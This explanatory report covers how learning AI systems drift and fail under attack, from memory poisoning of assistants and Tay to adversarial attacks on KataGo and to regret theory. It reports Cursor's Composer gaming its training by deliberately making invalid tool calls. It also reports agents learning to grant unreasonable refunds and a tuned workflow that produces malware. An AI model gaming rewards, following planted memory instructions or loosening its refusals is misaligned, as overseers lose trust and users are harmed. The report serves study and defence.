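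Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This was one simulation with few test queries, but it shows that a single event can change behaviour that has been stable for dozens of rounds.

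The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative regards memory as easier to repair than weights, because people can delete a harmful document but don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. Deleting the document leaves behind any content that the agent has already copied into summaries or working rules. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair those summaries and rules.

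### Data supplied by an opponent

Someone who controls part of a learner's data can steer what it learns. The car's update rule gives the latest seven observations a combined weight of 1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 52%, so rivals who supply seven in a row determine more than half of the estimate.

An early public case was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Tay's website promised the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* records that Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, because Tay was posting offensive messages. In an apology quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), Microsoft vice president Peter Lee wrote that the company had run user studies and stress-tested Tay under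 various conditions. He blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that Tay then added the phrases to its vocabulary. Only adding the phrases would be learning, since a program that does not learn could have posted the same insults if it had a repeat command. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that Microsoft's tests did not anticipate hostile users than that hostile data corrupted a learning system.

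Companies now routinely try to plant data in AI systems' memory as a form of marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 60 days, hidden behind links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a link opened the user's AI assistant with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked, and their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

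Filters have trouble catching an attacker's entries when they are well made. *Forget to Improve* notes that an attacker can write an entry that helps with the attacker's own queries, so a memory that keeps whatever proves useful will keep it. *DriftGuard* (2026) argues that an entry's content doesn't reveal whether it caused a change in behaviour, and that finding out requires estimating what the agent would have done without it.

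### Agents that rewrite their own tools and code

Some agents can change the software around their language model, including their instructions and tools. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes one that raised its score from 17% to 53% on a sample of real programming problems by editing its own code. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a separate model reads an agent's test logs and proposes a change, which the agent then makes to its own code. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent edits the code around its model even while working on a task.

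Shao and colleagues tested whether such changes create new dangers. In each of 25 cases, an agent received a harmless task for which it might write a tool, then a similar task with a hidden trap. For example, it first had to unpack an ordinary archive, then one that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. In slightly more than half of these failures, the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

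The team also let a program optimise a coding agent's workflow for 20 rounds. The agent then refused only 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3%. A reviewer would have had little reason to object to the new workflow, which generated three answers and combined them into one. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, so a harmful request could produce working malware instead of a harmless imitation.

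### How common learning during use is in 2026

Deployed language models commonly learn through memory, but their weights are rarely updated continuously. Chen and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that weights typically stay fixed after deployment. *DriftGuard*, from November, calls persistent memory a standard component of production-grade agents. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds that some systems revise their own instructions, with a person approving the changes. These are informed descriptions, not counts of deployed systems.

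According to Transformer, exceptions include social media feeds, which adjust to users' interests in real time. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the software company Cursor trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version's weights stay fixed while people are using it.

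### Wallach's argument that learning systems cannot be retested

In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to governments discussing autonomous weapons, the ethicist Wendell Wallach (2016) argued that a system that is constantly learning cannot be retested. He said that only exhaustive testing can show whether a complex adaptive system will behave in uncertain ways. Every software fix or new feature can change the system's behaviour and require another round of tests, which no military can afford for a system that engineers keep upgrading. Learning makes this worse because each new task or strategy can also change the behaviour, and even the algorithm that processes the information can be altered. He concluded that deploying weapons that can change their own programming would be foolhardy.

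The premise about exhaustive testing is too strong, for the same reasons as in the Air Force's argument about near-infinite states. Retesting is also possible, because testers can copy a system's parameters and memory at any moment and test the copy, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. But the original keeps learning during the tests. If it updates every second and the tests take a week, the results apply to a version that is about 600,000 updates old. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares the way test results go out of date to a half-life, but the customer-service agent that collapsed at round 60 suggests that this doesn't always happen at a steady rate. Wallach's conclusion holds for a system that can change quickly and without restriction, and each of the usual replies removes one of those conditions.

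Freezing the system stops these changes. Gabe Goodhart of IBM describes the trust that static weights create: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." This holds only if developers freeze the memory as well as the weights. A frozen drone can't adapt to a new jamming tactic that its policy doesn't already cover, while the jammer can keep studying the drone. Test results for a frozen system can also stop applying. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) stresses that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and an opponent can change that context.

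Releasing updates in tested batches allows some adaptation. Cursor updates the weights of its coding model, Composer, using billions of tokens of user interactions, then checks the new version for regressions before release. Even a five-hour update cycle is far too slow against a jammer that changes tactics within a minute. Tested batches can also introduce unwanted behavior. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer could avoid a penalty on a hard task by deliberately making one, and training reinforced this. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed this by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward.

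Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, anticipated that a system learning in the field could pick up a "bad habit", and they expected regression testing to continue after release. U.S. policy already required such testing when autonomous weapons changed. They suggested that approval might have to rest on a system's entire test history. In the car example, that history would show the gap shrinking, which a comparison of consecutive versions would miss.

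Developers can also limit what may change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping safety behaviour in stable components, separate from those that learn, and re-evaluating a system once it has moved a set distance from the tested version. Orr and VanZwieten apply a strict version of this approach to launch vehicles, for which many adaptive methods are too complex to analyse or certify. Their controller adapts only one number, the gain, which sets how strongly the rocket corrects its course. This leaves much less to test, but the rocket can't learn a new manoeuvre. A small adaptive part doesn't guarantee safety either. NASA's X-15 research aircraft used a similar adaptive gain, and the interaction between its controller and the aircraft's dynamics contributed to a fatal crash in 1967.

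A proof about the update rule can cover every version that learning might produce, without retesting. In the car example, each new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and an observation, so it always lies between the two. If engineers make the car treat any observed gap below 15 metres as 15, an estimate that starts at 20 can never fall below 15, whatever the rivals do. But the rivals can still push the estimate almost to 15, so engineers have to make sure the car is safe with an estimate that low. The proof also does not predict how often events will happen, and it depends on a rule simple enough to analyse, which the training of a large neural network usually is not.

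## How an opponent finds failures that ordinary tests miss

Suppose one sequence of actions and reactions in 10<sup>9</sup> makes a system fail. A million tests of randomly chosen sequences would have about a 0.1% chance of including a failure, and testers would need about 690 million tests for an even chance. If the sequences in use were also random, the system could run a million times a year and fail about once in a thousand years. But an opponent who finds a failing sequence can repeat it until engineers fix the problem.

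Opponents can also search far more efficiently than random tests do. Suppose the failure requires nine particular reactions in a row, each with ten options, so that random reactions produce it about once in a billion attempts. If the opponent can tell after each reaction whether that reaction weakened the system, it can work out the sequence one reaction at a time, in at most 90 attempts. Without that feedback, it may need up to a billion.

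### How an attacker beat a superhuman Go program

The best-documented example comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board with 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, which removes the whole group from the board.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

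The team trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it played early, weak versions first. As it began to win, it moved on to stronger versions that used more search. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

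A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The team then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

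When the team repeated the training against this patched version, the new adversary found a different attack, the *cyclic attack*. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills the empty points next to it. KataGo's network wrongly treats the ring as safe. For most of the game, it puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

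The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search helped KataGo only a little. An unpatched version still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which would take a good home computer over an hour. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

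Amateurs can nevertheless beat the adversary. It learned only what works against KataGo, and its moves are poor unless the other player overlooks the danger to the ring. A human who sees the danger can save the ring, and the adversary has no other way to win. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. A ranking based on ordinary games would place the adversary near the bottom, and nobody could tell from that ranking that it could beat the program at the top.

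KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Years of games against people who were trying to play well had tested KataGo extensively, but not in the kinds of games that expose these weaknesses.

### Three defences and nine rounds

People can quickly learn to recognise the cyclic attack, so one might expect a superhuman program to learn to recognise it too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to remove the weakness and trained new attackers against each.

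The simplest defence is to train on examples of the attack. KataGo's developer, David Wu, began doing this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks stopped losing to the original adversary. But when the researchers resumed training the adversary against a defended network, the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took 8% of the computing used for the defence and only a slight change in the adversary's strategy.

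Another attacker found a weakness that does not involve rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Training the attacker took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues then trained KataGo and its attacker in alternating rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. However, the attacker from the end of the ninth round still won 42% of games when the defended program used 65,536 visits. Training that attacker took 26% of the computing used for the defended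 program.

The team also trained a new attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the program's computing. All of these attackers captured a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. The differences are subtle to a human and make the attack no harder to stop, but each was enough to get past a defence trained on the others.

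Wu had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, might judge the safety of a group by a local method that fails on large groups. As a third defence, the researchers therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at the level of top human players, but an attacker still beat it in 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both copies misjudge.

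| Program attacked | Attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's or the transformer's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on example positions | Gift | 91% | 512 |
| Same | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same | Cyclic | 27% | 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | Cyclic | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 42% | 65,536 |
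| Same | Cyclic, fresh attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Same | Same fresh attacker | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article on the website of FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study. As the table shows, a win rate means little without the search budget. At 512 visits, the December 2023 network already plays far better than any human, yet it loses to the gift attack nine times in ten. The fresh attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits rarely won at 4,096, and further training did not improve it. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page of example games, likewise describes the defended program as easy to attack until it uses a lot of search.

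Each defence worked against the attacks used in its training, and after nine rounds it took much more effort to find an attack that worked at high search budgets. The attackers in the nine-round experiment also used 18 times as much computing as the defensive training did. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, if researchers could find ways to generate the attacks faster.

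The nine rounds are, however, discouraging for prediction. A tester who had played the final program against every earlier attacker would have correctly measured a loss rate of a few percent against them, but the next attacker beat the program far more often.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since become stronger. On 29 July 2026, its developers released the first official version to support transformer models, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. They plan to use transformers for self-play too.

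A week before that release, KataGo lost a match to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin studied the program for months and won 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He built up territory in the deciding game and avoided complicated fights, so he seems to have won by good play rather than by the cyclic attack. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin said before the match that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible. By contrast, a Go expert on Wang's team had used the cyclic attack to beat a KataGo program despite giving it a nine-stone handicap.

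It is not yet known whether a newly trained attacker could beat the latest networks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network mixing transformer blocks with conventional ones plays better and can handle the circular pattern. This is somewhat encouraging, but KataGo's earlier networks also learned to handle the circular patterns they had trained on, and lost to new ones. The vision transformer also lost 78% of its games, so changing the network may not be enough.

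### Equal in ordinary play, unequal under attack

A gap between average and worst-case performance, similar to the one in Go programs, also appears in a card game with hidden information. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, compared two programs for *Legends of Code and Magic*, a game designed for AI competitions. ByteRL, the reigning champion, plays without search, while Rubin's program looks ahead by guessing what cards the opponent may hold. In one configuration, Rubin's program won 50.5% of games against ByteRL, so a tester would have called them equally good.

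Rubin then trained attackers against frozen copies of ByteRL and of two versions of the searching program. The attackers eventually won 90% of games against ByteRL, but only 62% against the version of the searching program that sampled 16 possibilities for the opponent's hidden cards and 69% against the version that sampled 64. Part of the gap may be because the searching program had its opponent's card list in these tests. In ordinary play, having the list raised its win rate against ByteRL to 59.6%. A tester who saw that modest edge in ordinary games would not have expected a gap of more than 20 points under attack.

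### Random and targeted interference

A jammer that transmits at random times may do little harm, while one that waits for a drone's final approach can ruin the flight with a few seconds of noise. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, measured this difference in simplified poker games, comparing games in which an attacker chose when to disable one of a player's options, such as raising, with games in which options disappeared at random.

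In the smallest version of Leduc poker, where the player can face about 50 different situations, random removal led to a loss of 1.17 points per hand and targeted removal to a loss of 2.57, which is 2.2 times as much. In the largest version, with 5,531 situations, the losses were 0.63 and 3.00, a ratio of 4.8. The ratio had already reached 4.6 in a version with 389 situations. It rose mostly because the loss from random removal fell, though the loss from targeted removal also grew.

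Kujur's analysis suggests why. If disabling an option forces the player to make an inferior move in situation *h*, the expected loss is roughly

ρ(*h*) × δ(*h*)

where ρ(*h*) is the probability that play reaches the situation and δ(*h*) is how much worse the forced move is. For example, a mistake that costs 3 points in a situation that arises in 10% of hands costs 0.3 points per hand, but the same mistake in a situation that arises in 0.1% of hands costs only 0.003. A larger game has many more situations that hardly matter, and random interference is mostly wasted on them. The attacker picks the few with a large product. In a very small game with only six situations there was little to choose from, and random removal sometimes did more damage.

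In a separate experiment on the smallest Leduc game, targeted interference did 2.2 times as much damage as random interference. Both affected the same number of situations, about 65, so the attacker's advantage did not come from interfering more often. Training the player to cope with options that disappeared at random helped a little in one variant and not at all in another. Protection against random faults may therefore do little against deliberate ones.

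These games are small, with at most five options per turn, and the attacker directly controlled what the player could do. The ratio was also lower outside poker, at 1.9 in a chase on a grid and 1.4 in a contest to collect resources. Many situations in the resource contest were about equally important, so the attacker gained less by choosing which to target. The results support the claim that targeting matters more when some situations are much more important than others, but one can't extrapolate the factor of 4.8 to a real weapon or vehicle.

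### Why one standard attack is not enough

Testers could respond by hiring or building their own attacker, but if that attacker fails, a different one may still succeed. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied simulated walking and running robots whose sensor readings an attacker could alter slightly. They trained six controllers, each with a different defence, and tested each against 432 versions of one attack that differed only in the settings used to train the attacker.

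For each defence, Andam and colleagues listed the most damaging 5% of the 432 attack settings, or about 22. The lists had little overlap, so an attacker tuned to break one controller was often ineffective against another. A tester who used the same few attackers on every controller could therefore mistake a badly tuned attack for a good defence. Earlier studies had typically used between 30 and about 200 attackers per controller, while Andam and colleagues used 2,328 across three types of attack.

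The controller with the best average score across the attacks collapsed under some of them, so the average hid the worst failures. Good performance without an attack could be just as misleading. In a simulation of a running robot, the controller with the highest normal score, 5,666, fell to −89, the lowest of the six scores, under the most effective attack. The controller trained with the team's own method had a lower normal score of 4,781 but never fell below 4,111. A stronger attack than those the team tried could lower that figure.

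### Excalibur shells in Ukraine

An opponent's adaptation can make test results useless even for a system that does not learn. Excalibur is a 155-millimetre artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates. The United States supplied it to Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, stated in written testimony to a subcommittee of the U.S. House Armed Services Committee in March 2024 that about 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did after six weeks, as Russian forces adapted their electronic warfare to counter them. The Washington Post (2024), citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported in *Russian jamming leaves some high-tech U.S. weapons ineffective in Ukraine* that the success rate fell below 10% over months and that Ukraine stopped using the shells in 2023.

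The two accounts differ on how long the decline took, and neither describes a controlled trial, so the exact percentages are uncertain. At a 70% hit rate, Ukrainian gunners needed between one and two shells per hit on average, while at 6% they needed about 17.

Excalibur's weakness, unlike KataGo's, was already well known. Engineers had long understood that a jammer could drown out GPS signals, which are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Tests could have shown how the shell behaved with and without a signal, but not how often it would have to fly without one, because that depended on where Russia put its jammers and how it improved them. Although the shell had not changed, a forecast of that frequency based on its first weeks in Ukraine would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten.

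### How much access a real opponent has

Few real opponents have the advantages of a laboratory attacker. Wang's adversary could play any number of games against a KataGo that never changed. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see which moves the network favoured, though it could not read the network's weights. Training the adversary would have taken about six years on one of the team's graphics processors. A military opponent may get only a handful of encounters, and in each it may lose equipment or reveal its methods. It often can't tell why an attack worked, and the target may receive an update before the opponent has learned enough.

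The experiments show that attackers do better with more access to their target. The new attacker that beat KataGo in 81% of games used KataGo's network during play to look ahead. When it didn't look ahead, it won 13%. The original adversary, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. In Kujur's poker experiments, an attacker that could see the player's private card caused a loss of 2.30 points per hand, compared with 1.71 for one that couldn't and 0.98 for random interference. Measured against random interference, the attacker that couldn't see the card caused a little over half as much extra loss as the one that could.

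However, someone needs this access only once, to find the weakness. After studying the adversary's games, the Go expert on Wang's team could carry out the cyclic attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server that had no connection with the team. Other people have used the attack against several other leading Go programs, including some whose code is not public.

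An opponent can sometimes recreate those conditions. Anyone can download KataGo, or buy a commercial drone and experiment on it in private. An army that captures a military drone intact may be able to run its software thousands of times. If every drone of that type uses the same frozen policy, whatever the army learns from one will apply to the rest. The Russian forces that jammed Excalibur only had to interfere with a signal the shell relied on, and did not need to copy or query its software.

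A successful laboratory attack proves that a failure exists and gives an idea of how much effort it takes to find. It does not show how often the system will fail in the field, which depends on who the opponents are, how many attempts they get and how quickly the defenders respond. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. The attacker would no longer have a fixed target, but the attacker's behaviour would also influence what the program learns.

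## Why experience may not reveal how an opponent will react

A learning system that has faced the same opponent for months has a long record of what the opponent did, but not of what the opponent would have done if the system had behaved differently. The system needs to know this before it changes its behaviour.

Suppose the jammer is silent in the first second of a flight and then always transmits on the channel the drone used one second earlier. A drone that stays on channel 1 for 100 seconds loses 99 seconds of video. It would have lost the same amount on channel 2, because the jammer would have followed it there. But the flight record shows that channel 2 was clear the whole time, which makes it look as if the drone would have lost nothing on that channel.

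### External regret and policy regret

*Regret* is the difference between what a learner lost and what it would have lost by doing something else. Let *f<sub>t</sub>*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>t</sub>*) be the learner's loss in round *t*, a number between 0 and 1, after it has taken actions *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>t</sub>*. The loss can depend on earlier actions because the opponent may have reacted to them.

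*External regret*, the usual measure, compares the learner with the best single action *y* and holds the past fixed:

max<sub>*y*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [*f<sub>t</sub>*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>t</sub>*) − *f<sub>t</sub>*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *y*)]

*Policy regret* compares the learner with one that had used *y* from the start, and includes the opponent's reactions to that:

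Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *f<sub>t</sub>*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>t</sub>*) − min<sub>*y*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *f<sub>t</sub>*(*y*, …, *y*)

If the learner chooses at random, both formulas use expected losses. The drone on channel 1 has an external regret of 99 and a policy regret of 0. The two measures are equal against weather, which doesn't react.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defined policy regret because external regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent adapts. External regret describes an impossible situation in which the opponent reacts to one series of actions while the learner plays another. A learner can reduce its external regret by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad, because no other action would then have done better.

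Low policy regret doesn't guarantee good performance either, because the formula above includes only constant alternatives. A drone that switched between channels 1 and 2 every second would have avoided the jammer and lost nothing.

The measure of regret that a learner minimises affects how it ends up playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in a single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a repeated version in which two learners that minimise external regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move get 0.6 each. Their external regret still grows in every round, because it is calculated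 with the other player's moves held fixed, and defecting against those moves would always have given a higher payoff.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that, against some opponents, any learner that does well on one measure of regret must do badly on the other. They consider this unlikely when the opponent pursues its own interests instead of trying to cause regret. If both sides use standard learning algorithms whose choices change little when the other side's last few moves change, both can have low regret on both measures, though how play unfolds may still be hard to predict.

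### When the first action decides everything

In the simplest hard case, the learner chooses between A and B and loses nothing in the first round. If it chooses A first, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does, but if it chooses B first, it never loses anything.

After 100 rounds, a learner that began with A has a total loss of 99. Its external regret is zero, because A and B give the same loss in every round once the first action is fixed. Its policy regret is 99 and grows by 1 each round. More experience doesn't help, because the learner's record is the same as it would be if both actions always failed.

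A real opponent could behave somewhat like this. Suppose a jammer can block all four channels at once but ignores any drone it takes for a civilian one. If the drone's first transmission reveals that it is military, every channel fails from then on, and the drone's record looks much the same as if its radio had broken.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari used this construction to prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. For any learner, there is an opponent that punishes it in every later round if it starts with a particular action. If the learner starts with that action with probability *p*, its expected policy regret is *p*(*T* − 1), which grows linearly with the number of rounds *T*. Choosing the first action at random reduces this regret but doesn't remove it. With four equally likely channels, it is still about 25 after 100 rounds.

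An opponent that can copy the learner's calculations can also do lasting harm. EXP3, a standard learning algorithm, gives each action a probability and updates these probabilities from the losses it receives. Suppose the opponent runs the same calculation and sets each action's loss equal to that action's current probability. Arora and colleagues show that EXP3 then drifts towards choosing all actions equally often, so with four actions it keeps losing about a quarter of a point per round. If a player stuck to any one action, their average loss would shrink towards zero.

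### Opponents with limited memory

Learning becomes possible if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's current action and the learner's last *m* actions. The learner can then repeat an action for more than *m* rounds and see how the opponent responds once the opponent's behaviour has settled.

The 2012 paper turns this into a general method. The learner divides the contest into batches of τ rounds, repeats one action throughout each batch, and gives an ordinary learning algorithm only the average loss. If that algorithm's external regret after *J* rounds is at most *R*(*J*), the policy regret of the batched version is at most

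τ*R*(*T*/τ) + *Tm*/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the middle term, which covers the rounds in which the opponent is still reacting to the previous batch, but they increase the first term because they leave fewer batches to learn from. For EXP3 with *k* actions, the best batch length gives a policy regret of about (*m* + 1)(7*k* log *k*)<sup>1/3</sup>*T*<sup>2/3</sup>. In 2014, Dekel and three other researchers proved that no algorithm can improve on the exponent 2/3 in general.

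Because *T*<sup>2/3</sup> grows more slowly than *T*, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With four channels and *m* = 1, the bound for a million seconds, or about 12 days, is roughly 68,000 seconds, or 7% of the total. Reducing this to 0.7% would take a thousand times as long. For a 100-second flight, the bound is more than 100 seconds, so it guarantees nothing.

Limited memory is also a stronger assumption than it sounds. Suppose a jammer blocks all four channels whenever, in the previous second, the drone used channel 1 or the jammer itself was blocking all four. The jammer looks back only one second, but after the drone uses channel 1 once, it blocks all four channels forever, because each second of blocking triggers the next. Its behavior can therefore depend on something the drone did arbitrarily long ago, so the batching guarantee doesn't apply. An engineer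 who took this jammer apart and found one second of memory could easily conclude that the guarantee does apply.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that players can carry information forward in this way, so they use a stricter condition. Once the latest rounds are fixed, the influence of earlier rounds on a player's choices must fade exponentially.

### Conditions for learning in longer contests

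*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extended the analysis to contests with changing states. Each contest, or episode, has *H* steps and *S* states, and the learner and opponent have *A* and *B* actions, respectively. A drone's flight might be one episode. The learner chooses a policy for each episode, and the opponent, which knows that policy and the learner's earlier ones, responds with its own.

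| Assumption about the opponent | Policy regret after *T* episodes |
|---|---|
| None, so its memory may be unlimited | At least proportional to *T* |
| Limited memory, but its way of responding may change | At least proportional to √(*T*(*SA*/*L*)<sup>*L*</sup>), where *L* is the number of policies it uses |
| Limited memory and an unchanging way of responding | At least proportional to *T* or *A<sup>HS</sup>*, whichever is smaller |
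| The same, with similar responses to similar policies and a memory of one episode | At most about *H*<sup>3</sup>*S*<sup>2</sup>*AB* + √(*H*<sup>5</sup>*SA*<sup>2</sup>*BT*) |
| The same, with a longer memory | At most proportional to √*T* for large *T*, with a larger factor |

The lower bounds mean that for every learner there is some opponent and some contest in which the learner does at least this badly. The upper bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

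With unlimited memory, the opponent can punish the learner's first policy forever, as in the example with A and B.

In the second row, the opponent doesn't need to react to the learner at all. It switches between *L* policies from one episode to the next, and the learner isn't told which one it faces. The proof builds on earlier work on environments that change secretly between episodes, where finding a policy within ε of the best can take on the order of (*SA*/*L*)<sup>*L*</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> episodes. With ten states, five actions and ten opponent policies, (*SA*/*L*)<sup>*L*</sup> is 5<sup>10</sup>, or about ten million, so coming within 0.1 of the best would take around a billion episodes. (The paper's summary gives the lower bound as √(*T*(*SA*)<sup>*H*</sup>) instead, which is also exponential.)

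To avoid this, Nguyen-Tang and Arora next assume that the opponent is *stationary*, meaning that it always responds to the same recent policies in the same way, but this still isn't enough. They describe an opponent with only two responses, which gives the learner a reward if it uses one particular policy and nothing if it uses any other. The learner has to try its policies one by one, and with two actions, ten states and ten steps there are 2<sup>100</sup> of them, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Seeing the opponent's policy after every episode doesn't help, because it doesn't show how the opponent would respond to a policy the learner hasn't tried.

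Because this opponent reacts to the policy as a whole, testing one policy provides no evidence about similar ones.

The last assumption, *consistency*, restores it. If two of the learner's policies choose actions in the same way in some state at some step, a consistent opponent responds to both in the same way there, however much the policies differ elsewhere. The learner then has to learn only *HSA* responses, which is 200 in the example instead of 10<sup>30</sup>. Policy regret can then grow as slowly as √*T*, so the average regret is a tenth as large with 100 times as many episodes.

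Even then, the guarantee becomes useful only after many episodes. With two actions on each side, ten states and ten steps, the bound for a memory of one episode falls below the largest possible regret only after about 150,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For longer memories, the bound also gets worse if some situations are possible but rare, because the learner has few chances to see how the opponent behaves in them. Small inconsistencies add regret proportional to *T*, which more experience doesn't remove.

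Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent would naturally be consistent, since playing well against a known strategy requires it. This seems too optimistic for contests with several steps. A jammer with a limited battery might stay silent early in a drone's flight if it knew the drone would send its most valuable video just before landing. If the drone changed only its plan for the landing, the jammer's best move at the start could change too, but a consistent jammer would have to keep that move the same.

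Later papers replace consistency with more flexible conditions. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2025), in *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation*, obtained the √*T* rate for a wide class of larger problems. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtained it for contests in which each side sees only part of the state. This result requires that small changes in the learner's policy cause only small changes in the opponent's response, and that a few consecutive observations reveal enough about the state. It also covers opponents whose memory fades gradually. Opponents that change how they respond over time remain an open problem. The algorithm may also need an impractical amount of computing.

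### What past performance can predict

If a frozen system faces a stationary opponent with limited memory, the opponent's response settles after a few episodes, and testers can count outcomes to estimate how often each occurs. They don't need the opponent to respond consistently across different policies, because the system's policy never changes. A learning system, however, may adopt a policy the opponent has never faced. Testers can then use past results to forecast how often each outcome will occur only if the opponent's responses to old policies reveal something about its responses to new ones.

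Stationarity can fail for frozen systems too, as it did for the Excalibur shells in Ukraine.

A record of past contests can't prove that an opponent has a limited memory or responds consistently. An opponent that has responded consistently to 1,000 policies may respond differently to the next, and one that seems to have forgotten an early encounter may be waiting for a better moment to use what it learned. The case for assuming either has to rest partly on other evidence, such as the opponent's equipment and goals.

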